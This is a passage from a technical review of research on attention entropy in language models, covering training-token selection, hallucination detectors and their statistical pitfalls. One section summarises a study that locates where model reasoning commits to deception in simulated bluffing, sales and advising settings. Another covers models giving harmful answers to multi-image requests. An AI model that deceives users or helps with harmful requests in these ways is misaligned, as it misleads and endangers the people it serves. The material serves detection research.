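| Explorers only, all runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Explorers only, runs that did not collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 |
| All, reweighted by entropy at layer 8 | 7.37 | 37.40 |
| All, reweighted by entropy at layer 20 | 9.75 | 37.15 |
| All, reweighted by entropy at layer 31 | 9.14 | 37.35 |

Training on anchors was stable but levelled off early. Training on explorers collapsed in five of eight runs, typically after about 22 steps. In some of the collapsed runs the answers shrank to almost nothing, and in others their length jumped or the reasoning gradually deteriorated. The three surviving runs did well on AIME, but counting only these runs makes explorers look better than they are. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.5-point gain amounts to about two problems.

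Random tokens scored higher than anchors, and their gradients were closer to those from all tokens, so low entropy doesn't identify the best tokens to learn from. The stronger finding is that training on high-entropy tokens alone is risky.

Several controls test whether entropy merely stands in for something simpler:

- **Position:** training on the first 20% of each answer almost completely failed. The last 20% did better but stayed well below training on all tokens.
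- **Next-token uncertainty:** across 97,995 tokens, attention entropy had a correlation of only −0.19 with output entropy. Training on the 20% of tokens with the most uncertain predictions gave an average of 34.35 but only 1.84 on AIME.
- **Size of the loss:** training on tokens with large losses improved the model gradually, and training on those with small losses barely worked. Neither matched the pattern for anchors and explorers.
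- **Scale of the updates:** dividing the loss by the number of all tokens, rather than only the selected ones, makes updates about five times smaller. Anchors worked either way. Explorers learned little with small updates and became unstable with large ones.

The uncertainty result is consistent with examples of individual words. "Wait" and "Maybe" were often hard to predict but had concentrated attention, while "divide" and "minus" were often predictable but had diffuse attention. The researchers also warn that attention entropy doesn't measure how far attention reaches.

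The reweighted runs kept all the tokens and changed their weights gradually. Over the first 80 steps, the weight on the lowest-entropy tokens fell from 1 to 0 and the weight on the highest-entropy tokens rose from 0 to 1. The best average, 37.40, came from entropy at layer 8. With layer 20, three seeds scored 37.70, 36.28 and 37.47, compared with 34.40, 34.85 and 33.92 for ordinary training. The gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. The method also raised the average from 37.49 to 41.06 on Qwen3-14B-Base and from 30.82 to 34.47 on Qwen2.5-7B.

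It is less clear why reweighting helps. The proposed explanation is that anchors stabilise training before explorers add harder material. But the reverse schedule, with explorers first, averaged 36.85, which is within the variation between seeds. The order seems to matter mainly on AIME, where the reverse schedule scored 3.78. Giving the same changing weights to randomly chosen tokens would test whether the gain depends on entropy or would come from any gradual reweighting.

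### Reading better reasoning into a small shift

Fu's argument from GPT-2 is weaker, because Fu changes the training and then uses attention to explain the result. Fu trained one model on about 16,400 short reasoning questions in four stages of increasing difficulty, and a baseline on all of them together. The curriculum model had a Gini coefficient of 0.860, compared with 0.863 for the baseline, and an entropy of 1.076 nats, compared with 1.054. Fu interprets this as the model "looking around" more before predicting a token, and suggests that this helps explain its better reasoning steps.

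The shift in entropy is equivalent to an increase from 2.87 to 2.93 effective positions. Broader attention may have improved the reasoning, since the share of steps that matched the reference rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but the share of correct final answers fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

The averages also don't show where the change occurred. Entropy rose by a reported 0.050 in the first four layers, 0.009 in the next eight and 0.007 in the last twelve, although Fu writes that it rose most in the deepest layers. The overall means match an unweighted average of these three groups, which differ in size. Weighting each group by its number of layers reduces the total rise from 0.022 to about 0.014, and more than half of that comes from the first four layers.

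Fu reports that the shift is statistically significant across the 288 heads in the 24 reported layers, but heads in one model aren't independent repetitions of the experiment. They share a weight initialization, data order and learning rate, so a different seed could shift many of them together. The test can show that two trained models differ, but it can't establish the curriculum as the cause.

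To support the claim about the curriculum, Fu would need to train several models with each method and treat each model's mean entropy as one observation. With five seeds per method, a difference of 0.022 nats would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between seeds were below about 0.015 nats. Fu averages accuracy over five seeds but doesn't report how much the attention statistics vary between seeds. The two methods should also use the same learning rates and number of updates, because both can affect entropy. In the accuracy curves, the curriculum run stops at about 10,000 updates, while the baseline continues to 60,000.

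Fu averages over 1,000 validation prompts, and repeatedly resampling them would show whether a few unusual prompts produce the difference between the two models. Both models would have to be given the same text, and the shift should appear across question types and wordings. More prompts can't replace more seeds, because they only make the measurements of the same two models more precise.

Linking the shift to reasoning would take further evidence, such as a finding that, among models trained the same way, those with higher entropy reason better. Fu also trained models on the four stages in a shuffled order and found that they learned less efficiently. If their attention is as diffuse as that of the models trained from easy to hard, broader attention can't explain the benefit of that order.

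## Detecting wrong, unsafe or deceptive answers

An attention statistic can detect a model's wrong answers without explaining them. It only has to rank wrong answers above right ones, including among answers that were not used to build the detector.

### Building a detector

Building a detector requires answers labelled as, for example, right or wrong. The model can write these answers itself, in which case the attention on wrong answers comes from the model making its own mistakes. A dataset can also supply the answers, and the attention then comes from the model reading someone else's mistakes.

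The researcher then chooses which tokens to measure attention at. The last token of the answer gives one attention distribution per head. Averaging the measurements across all the answer's tokens is less noisy but can hide a brief lapse. Taking the maximum across tokens can catch the lapse but tends to give higher values for longer answers.

Detectors also differ in how they use layers and heads. The simplest detector averages a metric over the heads in one layer and sets in advance how to interpret the average, for example by treating higher entropy as a sign of error. Alternatively, a classifier can take one number per head and learn the weights and their signs.

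Any choice made by looking at the results can fit noise. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. If none of them could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, each head's AUROC on 200 right and 200 wrong answers would still vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the heads were also independent, the best one would reach about 0.6 by chance. Choosing the best layer, statistic or direction has the same effect on a smaller scale. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually separate its training data perfectly, even if the inputs are random.

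The remedy is to make these choices on one set of answers and measure the AUROC on another, keeping all answers to the same question in the same set. Holding out a whole dataset or task is a stricter test. The detector should also beat simple baselines, such as answer length and output entropy.

Output entropy is a demanding baseline because it doesn't require choosing a layer or head. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four models on 100 answerable questions and 100 questions designed to provoke fabrication. Output entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length. They also measured summaries of attention but didn't use them for detection, partly because of the choices involved. For citations, the output entropy signal reversed, with lower entropy for invented references than for real ones.

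### Reading right and wrong answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared attention entropy with other detectors on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 items from each of four datasets. TruthfulQA has false answers that resemble common human errors. HaluEval-QA adds a passage of evidence to each question. FEVER consists of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The fourth dataset is synthetic and contains simple statements, such as one naming Paris or Berlin as the capital of France. The models read answers supplied by the datasets and did not generate their own.

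The entropy detector averages the heads' entropies at the last token of the answer and treats a higher value as a sign of hallucination. Aiersilan computed it at the first, middle and last layers and reported the best result. The linear probe takes as input the hidden state, the model's main vector, at the same token, and the table gives its AUROC at the best layer. The last column gives the best result from three methods that sample new answers to the question and measure how much they vary.

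| Dataset | Model | Attention entropy (layer) | Linear probe | Best sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 (first) | 0.998 | 0.529 |
| HaluEval-QA | Mistral-7B | 0.902 (first) | 0.998 | 0.467 |
| HaluEval-QA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.866 (first) | 0.997 | 0.522 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.603 (last) | 0.914 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 0.581 (last) | 0.904 | 0.541 |
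| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.489 (middle) | 0.915 | 0.506 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.686 (middle) | 0.955 | 0.518 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 0.580 (middle) | 0.960 | 0.527 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.609 (last) | 0.921 | 0.502 |
| Synthetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 (last) | 1.000 | 0.518 |
| Synthetic | Mistral-7B | 0.774 (middle) | 0.998 | 0.528 |
| Synthetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.683 (last) | 1.000 | 0.502 |

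First-layer entropy separates right from wrong answers well on HaluEval-QA, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. On the other three datasets, entropy reaches only 0.489 to 0.774, and the best layer varies by model. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the evidence when the passage supports the answer, but a difference in format between right and wrong answers could also explain the high scores on HaluEval-QA.

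The linear probe does better in every row, which isn't surprising, since it receives thousands of numbers per answer and the entropy detector receives one. Some of the probe's scores may be too high, because Aiersilan balanced the split by label only, so a question's right answer can be in the training data and its wrong answer in the test data. The synthetic set also has 400 items but only 156 distinct statements, a true and a false version of each of 78 facts. Many items are presumably repeats or close variants, and the probe may have seen some of the test statements in training. Choosing the best layer matters less, since Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower scores by at most 0.02.

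The sampling methods' poor results are weak evidence against them. These methods score the question without using the supplied answer, so they can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Aiersilan makes the same point and expects them to do better on answers that the model generates.

Reporting only the best of three layers, while always treating high entropy as the warning sign, can also hide layers where the relationship is reversed. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 would be a good detector if low entropy were the warning sign, since its AUROC would then be 0.8, but this table omits it whenever another layer scores higher.

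### Answers the model writes itself

Van Dijk tested a detector on answers that the models generated, which is closer to practical use. The detector is a linear probe that takes each head's divergence from uniform attention (maximum possible entropy minus actual entropy), averaged over the answer's tokens. A penalty pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. The table shows the probe's AUROC in cross-validation, where each answer is scored by a probe trained on other answers.

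| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from a supplied text) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These results are competitive with those of other methods. For Llama-3.2-3B, a probe on hidden states scored 0.850 on TriviaQA and 0.823 on TruthfulQA. For Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.70. Van Dijk took these figures from other papers, so differences in prompts or grading could explain some of the gaps.

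The probe doesn't identify a stable set of heads. It selected no single head across all four datasets, and no single head position across all three models. On TriviaQA, deleting the 50 most heavily weighted heads from its inputs raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads must carry overlapping information, and some of the weights probably fit noise. On TruthfulQA, the probe has 672 inputs for Llama-3.2-3B, but each random sample contains only 272 questions.

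Part of the signal comes from the question. On TriviaQA, attention within the prompt, measured before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for attention at the answer's tokens. The probe may partly be detecting questions that are hard for the model. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 for correctness, which van Dijk treats as a weak reverse correlation. Scoring shorter answers as more likely to be correct would give 0.64, so length is a serious alternative predictor.

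Van Dijk also locates the signal in factual words, since 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence were named entities. This is weak evidence, because named entities made up 67% of all 1,445 words in the sample, and the most extreme 1% is only about 15 words.

### Entropy spikes in mathematical reasoning

An average over a long solution can hide the step where the reasoning fails. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore included the highest attention entropy in a solution as well as the mean. They also measured how much entropy differs between layers at each step and averaged this over the solution. Their classifier used these features and a measure of attention confidence to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The baseline classifier used output entropy and output probability.

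| Test | Model | Output baseline | Attention features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 |

More and Pawar suggest that attention becomes more informative in larger models and on harder problems, but they caution that their design can't separate the two effects. The table doesn't support the suggestion about model size. On MATH-500, the AUROC of the attention features fell slightly from the smaller model to the larger one, and their gain over the output baseline grew only because the baseline fell more.

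In the larger model's classifier, a high maximum entropy predicted failure, while mean entropy had a weight of the opposite sign. The classifier therefore uses the contrast between a solution's peak entropy and its average, which fits a spike. But long solutions also have more chances to produce a high peak, and their raw entropy can reach higher values, and the baseline doesn't include length. The reported p-values are probably too small, because they treat repeated splits of the same data as separate observations. The larger model's result is based on 254 problems.

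### Separating images from text

Acharya and colleagues found that when two medical models hallucinated, their attention tended to be concentrated within the question and diffuse across the image. They built a detector, MAGIC, on this finding. For each head, it computes one Gini coefficient over the weights on text tokens and another over the weights on image tokens, then combines the coefficients with a linear probe. They used three datasets of questions about radiology, pathology and endoscopy images, and labeled hallucinations with an automatic score for medical text.

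| Model | Dataset | Undivided | Text only | Image only | Both | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | VQA-RAD | 0.536 | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.708 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | PathVQA | 0.583 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Kvasir-VQA-x1 | 0.637 | 0.863 | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| MedGemma-4B | VQA-RAD | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| MedGemma-4B | PathVQA | 0.723 | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
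| MedGemma-4B | Kvasir-VQA-x1 | 0.627 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.831 |

Splitting the attention into text and image parts raises the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.27. If attention to text becomes more concentrated while attention to images becomes more diffuse, a single Gini coefficient can miss both changes. Some of the gain may also arise because masked zeros distort the undivided version's coefficient, if that version pools the whole attention table.

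The advantage over other attention-based methods is small, ranging from a gain of 0.015 to a loss of 0.012. In five of the six rows, the best of these methods is an adaptation of Lookback Lens, a routing measure that compares attention to the supplied material with attention to the newly written text. The Gini coefficients can't capture how attention is divided between the two, because halving every weight on the image leaves the image coefficient unchanged.

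No single head reliably separates hallucinated answers from sound ones. Among the most significant heads, the two groups differed on average by 0.27 to 0.75 standard deviations. If both groups' values were normally distributed with the same spread, even the largest of these differences would give an AUROC of only about 0.70.

### Finding the hallucinated words

A warning about a whole answer doesn't show which part to distrust. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) tried to identify individual hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Llama-3-8B processed responses that other models had written, so the method also works for text from models whose attention isn't accessible.

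The detector uses three features for each token and head: the average attention the token receives from later tokens, the entropy of that incoming attention, and the normalised entropy of the attention the token gives to earlier tokens. A small transformer uses these features to label each token as hallucinated or not. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A high score means that the detector finds most of the hallucinated tokens and raises few false alarms.

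| Detector | Question answering | Describing data | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average incoming attention only | 54.6 | 54.2 | 40.5 |
| With both entropies added | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to find hallucinations | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Adding the two entropies improves F1 by 1.1 points for describing data and 2.2 for summarising. The gain for question answering is uncertain, because the reported precision and recall of the first detector imply an F1 of 50.4 rather than 54.6. Ogasa and Arase didn't test the two entropies separately, so the gain from ordinary attention entropy may be smaller.

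The attention features beat fine-tuning on two of the three tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B processes the text instead, their margin shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.3 for describing data but stays at 1.1 for summarising. Lookback Lens had an F1 score close to zero because hallucinated tokens are rare and it labelled almost every token as sound. F1 doesn't show whether the detector's underlying scores would still rank tokens usefully. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, raised the score for summarising from 42.7 to 44.5 but didn't help on the other tasks.

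### Why the direction differs

Four of these studies give some indication of direction, and they disagree.

| Study | Statistic | Attention in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan, on HaluEval-QA | Raw entropy in the first layer | More diffuse |
| More and Pawar | Highest raw entropy in a solution | More diffuse |
| Van Dijk, on TriviaQA | Most extreme divergence from uniform | More concentrated |
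| Acharya and colleagues | Gini coefficient over text | Mostly more concentrated |
| Acharya and colleagues | Gini coefficient over images | Mostly more diffuse |

The task probably explains part of this. When the task includes an evidence passage, a model reading an answer has something specific to attend to only if the passage supports it. TriviaQA has no passage, so a model can instead concentrate its attention on a misleading word in the question. But the medical models show both directions within the same answers, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

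Layer depth doesn't explain it either. In MedGemma, some heads in layers 17 and 23 have more concentrated text attention in hallucinated answers, while other heads in those layers have more diffuse image attention. Among the five most significant image heads in LLaVA-Med, attention is more diffuse in layers 11, 15 and 27 and more concentrated in layers 18 and 21. These five heads show no simple change from early to late layers, though five are too few to rule out a pattern.

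If wrong answers are longer, raw entropy can make them look more diffuse while divergence from uniform makes them look more concentrated, even if each attention head follows the same rule as before. Suppose the number of visible tokens grows from 40 to 60. If a head spreads its weight evenly over half of them, its entropy rises from 3.00 to 3.40 while its divergence stays at 0.69. If a head always attends equally to two tokens, its entropy stays at 0.69 while its divergence rises from 3.00 to 3.40. Longer answers were more often wrong in van Dijk's data, so this could account for some of the conflict.

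Attention sinks are another plausible cause. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 20 others. If less of the text is relevant to the head in a wrong answer and its sink weight rises to 0.8, its entropy falls from 1.87 to 1.10. The lower entropy looks like sharper focus, although the head is putting less weight on the rest of the text.

This would fit the difference between the first layer and later ones. If sinks form only after the first layer, as in Llama-2-7B, low entropy in the first layer is more likely to mean focus on relevant words, while in later layers it may often mean that a head is idle. Sinks could also explain why text attention looks concentrated when the medical models hallucinate, if the first token counts as text.

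None of these studies separates the sink from the remaining weights, so this is still a hypothesis. To test it, one would compute the sink weight, the entropy of the remaining weights and the divergence on the same answers, with right and wrong answers matched for length. Without such a test, learning the direction for each head on the intended task is safer than assuming it.

### Unsafe answers to several images

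*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found lower attention entropy in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Its benchmark has 2,676 harmful requests whose intent becomes clear only when a model combines several images with the text. Entropy was measured in two chat models and two reasoning models, which gave harmful answers to between 74% and 88% of the requests.

Chen and colleagues averaged raw entropy over the heads in each layer, divided every answer into segments, and subtracted the average for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones. In the chat models, safe answers had higher entropy across many layers. In the reasoning models, the gap was mainly in the early segments, which roughly correspond to the written reasoning. Requests with a single image showed no clear pattern. They suggest that the models may concentrate on solving the puzzle and neglect safety.

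The label "safe" complicates that explanation. In these four models, only 0.4% to 3.8% of the safe answers on the benchmark were refusals that correctly identified the harm. Between 72% and 90% were evasive, such as general scientific background that didn't help with the request, and most of the rest misunderstood the request. The entropy analysis also left out answers under 1,000 characters, which would remove many short refusals. The analysis therefore mainly compares detailed harmful instructions with long, vague text, and vague text may have more diffuse attention whether or not safety is involved.

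Length could contribute to the entropy gap in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where safe multi-image answers averaged 811 tokens and unsafe ones 639, because longer answers have a higher maximum entropy. Length is an unlikely explanation for the gap in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where the averages were 2,480 and 2,487. Chen and colleagues present the gaps only as heatmaps of averages, without an AUROC or a test on held-out requests, so it isn't known how well entropy would identify an individual unsafe answer.

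### Where reasoning commits to deception

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which a model's reasoning becomes likely to end in deception. They built five simulated settings that reward deception but don't instruct the model to deceive: a bluffing card game, a maze guide paid per instruction, a financial adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate negotiating an offer. The rules of each setting determine whether the final action counts as deceptive.

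To find the turning point, the researchers kept the reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised the deceptive share by more than 0.3, for example from 10 of the 50 continuations to 30, they called it a deceptive commitment. They applied this method to 100,000 reasoning traces from four models.

They then trained classifiers to recognise these sentences from attention at each sentence's last token, and compared two kinds of feature. Concentration features include entropy, the largest weight, the sum of the five largest weights and the sum of squared weights. The four grounding features are routing measures. Two compare the average weight per token in the current sentence with that in earlier text, and two describe how attention is divided within the earlier text. If the current sentence's 10 tokens receive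 a total weight of 0.3 and the previous sentence's 20 tokens receive 0.2, the averages are 0.03 and 0.01, and the grounding ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75.

Each classifier was trained on four settings and tested on the fifth, which is much harder than a random split. The table shows the average AUROC. The three R1 models are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | R1 Llama-8B | R1 Qwen-7B | R1 Qwen-14B |
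|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Concentration | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Change in concentration | 0.625 | 0.610 | 0.666 | 0.678 |
| Grounding | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Change in grounding | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.720 | 0.715 |
| Hidden state | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| All attention features and compressed hidden state | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

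Concentration beats the word-based classifier in every model, so it carries some information that transfers between settings. Grounding scores 0.04 to 0.08 higher than concentration, so where the attention goes is more informative than how concentrated it is. Grounding's advantage is less clear for honest commitments, the sentences that sharply reduce the chance of deception. Concentration scores slightly higher than grounding on these sentences in two models (0.604 against 0.598, and 0.649 against 0.645), although both gaps are well within the margin of error. Change in grounding beats both measures in all four models.

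Part of a classifier's performance could come from sentence position alone, which none of the baselines tests. Raw entropy and the grounding ratio both depend on how much text precedes a sentence, and the first deceptive commitment in a trace came 57% to 67% of the way through on average. Incompetence can also be mislabeled as deception, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, because any recommendation off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive.

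The score with the best AUROC, 0.755, would also produce many false alarms in use. If one sentence in 20 were a deceptive commitment, and the scores of deceptive commitments and other sentences followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that caught half of the commitments would raise about six false alarms for each one it caught.

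## Separating computation from style, format and model family

A model asked for the capital of France might output "Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris." Both answers depend on the same fact, but the second has more tokens, repeats words from the question and ends in a full stop, and each of these differences changes the attention weights.

Distributional style is the way attention typically spreads because of text length, format, wording and model family, regardless of the task. If the wrong answers in a dataset share a style that the right ones lack, attention entropy can detect the wrong answers from style alone.

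### How style changes the spread of attention

Longer texts raise the maximum entropy, and every extra token takes some weight from the others. Punctuation also affects these metrics because some heads use it as a sink, so turning a paragraph into a bulleted list adds tokens that can absorb their weight. Tokenisers split rare words, so a head that attends to one such word may divide its weight among several pieces.

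Repetition can change an induction head's entropy without changing its computation. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If a phrase has appeared once before, the head can put nearly all its weight on one position, so its entropy is low. If the phrase has appeared four times and the head divides its weight equally among the four positions, its entropy is 1.39 nats.

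Prompt templates add marker tokens around the user's text, and often a long system message before it. These tokens give the model more positions to attend to, and some can become attention sinks. Two datasets with identical questions can therefore produce different attention entropies if their templates differ.

Model families also differ in their mix of heads. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, sorted heads by the shape of their attention. Llama models had many heads with a strong sink, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had many that spread their weight broadly.

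### Why averages favour style

Suppose 3 of a model's 1,000 heads carry a behaviour such as deception, and the normalised entropy of each falls by 0.5 when the behaviour occurs. Deceptive answers also happen to be slightly longer, which raises the normalised entropy of every head by 0.01. Within each group of answers, the mean over all heads varies from one answer to the next with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the values follow normal distributions, each cause alone would have this effect:

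| Cause | Heads affected | Change per head | Change in the mean | AUROC of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3 | −0.5 | −0.0015 | 0.54 |
| Style | 1,000 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.76 |

Together they raise the mean by 0.0085. The three heads responsible become much more focused during deception, but a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that attention becomes more diffuse. If each head's entropy varied between answers with a standard deviation of 0.1, any one of the three would detect deception with an AUROC above 0.99.

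Averaging over tokens dilutes the behaviour's effect further. If the three heads change at only 5 of an answer's 500 tokens, their contribution to the mean shrinks from 0.0015 to 0.000015, while a style that affects every token still contributes 0.01. Averaging removes noise that is independent from head to head, but not a shift that all the heads share.

A classifier with one input per head could find the three heads, but it could also add up a thousand small shifts caused by style. If those shifts separate the training examples well enough, training does not favour the three heads. A better classifier therefore can't solve the problem without better data or controls.

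### A classifier given only length and format

The easiest control is to train a second classifier on simple style features, such as the answer's length, punctuation and line breaks, and test it on the same held-out answers. If it performs as well as the attention detector, there is no evidence that attention features improve detection. Comparing the style classifier with one trained on both sets of features shows how much attention features improve detection beyond style alone.

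Answer length alone is often a strong predictor of hallucination. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. At least half of the faithful answers are shorter than the shortest hallucinated answer, which has 28 words.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) compared attention features with text-only classifiers on three datasets in which each answer comes with a source text. The features came from running Qwen3 models of four sizes on existing answers. One set of seven features summarised maximum weight, normalised entropy, the order-2 effective number of positions and sink strength in selected heads. A larger set recorded how much attention the most-attended tokens received in every head. The text-only classifiers were given the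 answer but not the source. The table gives the AUROCs, with ranges across the four model sizes.

| Input | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench, partly length-matched | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.702 | 0.580 | 0.574 |
| Which words the answer contains | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Seven attention features | 0.838–0.856 | 0.627–0.660 | 0.642–0.666 |
| Most-attended tokens, every head | 0.866–0.880 | 0.801–0.877 | 0.774–0.803 |

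The seven features do about as well on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ as a classifier given the answer's text but not the source, and clearly better on RAGTruth. However, the RAGTruth answers come from six models, and if some hallucinate more than others, the features could partly be detecting which model wrote the answer. The larger feature set beats the text-only classifiers on all three datasets. It has more inputs, but it also doesn't average over heads.

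Attention statistics also predicted grammatical acceptability better than length did. In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) took four statistics from each of BERT's 144 heads: average entropy, average maximum weight, average weight from each token to itself, and the asymmetry of attention between pairs of tokens. A linear classifier then used these statistics to judge whether sentences in the CoLA dataset were acceptable English. Its Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) was 0.639 on in-domain sentences and 0.508 on out-of-domain ones. Two classifiers given only measures of length scored 0.000 on both sets because they labelled every sentence acceptable.

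This is fairly good evidence that length doesn't explain the result, but AlMarri warns that a length classifier can fail even when the features contain information about length. For example, a linear classifier would miss the pattern if very short and very long sentences were both more often unacceptable. The result also may not extend to ordinary models, because this BERT had already been trained on CoLA's labels, which could have shaped its attention. AlMarri took the attention scores from the records of an earlier run and could not recompute them.

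Another way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four equal groups by length and tests a detector that uses a model's internal states on each. The detector's AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length differences between the groups can't explain its success.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) measures the correlation between a confidence score and answer length after removing the effect of correctness from both. The correlation is near zero on the PopQA questions (−0.02 to −0.04) but reaches −0.18 for one model on TriviaQA, so length still has some influence on the score there. Researchers could apply both checks unchanged to attention entropy.

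### Matched pairs that differ only in content

A stricter control compares texts that are identical except for the error in one of them. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from assistants that use software tools, shows why this control is useful. In its first version, 99.0% of the examples of one type of hallucination ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". Two other types were recognisable from the length of the final answer.

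In the dataset, the repeated phrase was reworded and the same patterns were added to correct answers. To control for length, the dataset pairs the hallucinated answers with counterfactual twins, which keep the answer word for word but change the context so that the answer becomes correct. For an answer with unsupported claims, for instance, the twin adds the missing support to the tool's output.

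Within such a pair, the answer's length and wording can't explain a difference in attention, but the context's length can. The creators lengthened the context when they added support for an answer, and shortened it when the answer had left something out. An analysis of attention entropy would therefore also need to match context length, perhaps by adding irrelevant text to the shorter version.

Aiersilan's synthetic dataset comes closest to a matched-pair test of attention entropy, because the true and false versions of a statement differ by one token. Entropy performed much worse on it than on HaluEval, where right and wrong answers differ in format. But the synthetic statements also lack a passage of evidence, so either that or the matched format could explain the lower scores.

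### Shuffled text

Shuffling the words of a text keeps its length and vocabulary but destroys most of its meaning. If a statistic separates two groups of texts equally well after shuffling, it probably depends on length or vocabulary.

Yang and Li trained small models from scratch on real books and on shuffled tokens. They measured the kept fraction, the share of positions a head needs to cover a set share of its attention. On real books, the median kept fraction fell from 0.67 to 0.30 as next-token accuracy rose to 0.41. On shuffled tokens, the kept fraction also fell, although accuracy stayed near the chance level of 0.05. Attention can therefore become more concentrated while a model learns almost nothing about predicting the next token, and they conclude that concentration alone isn't proof of useful learning.

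Training on real text concentrates attention in more heads than training on random bytes does. In two other small models trained on real text, about 93% and 75% of heads ended up putting 90% of their attention on a tenth of the positions or fewer. Models trained on random bytes also developed some heads like this.

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, instead shuffled a message sent to a model. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks with a command-line tool that always failed. When the model kept retrying, they inserted one of five messages and measured the share of attention that the last 50 generated tokens placed on it. This measures where attention goes rather than how concentrated it is, but the same question applies of whether attention reflects a text's influence or its style.

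| Message | Words | Attention to the message | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, shuffled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

Only the reassuring first-person message clearly changed what the model did. The shuffled version of the same message received the most attention but had no effect on how often the model gave up.

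Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention scores to lexical surprise, or how unusual the wording is. Message length explains much of that order equally well, because the four readable messages rank the same by attention as by word count. The shuffled and original versions offer a cleaner comparison, since both contain the same 36 words. Shuffling raised attention from 0.427 to 0.548 while removing the effect on behaviour, so strange word order does seem to attract attention.

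This result is also a reason to be careful about using shuffling as a control. Shuffled text is itself unusual, so a change in attention after shuffling may not come from the loss of meaning. Substituting a different but equally natural sentence avoids that problem but changes the vocabulary.

### A new dataset

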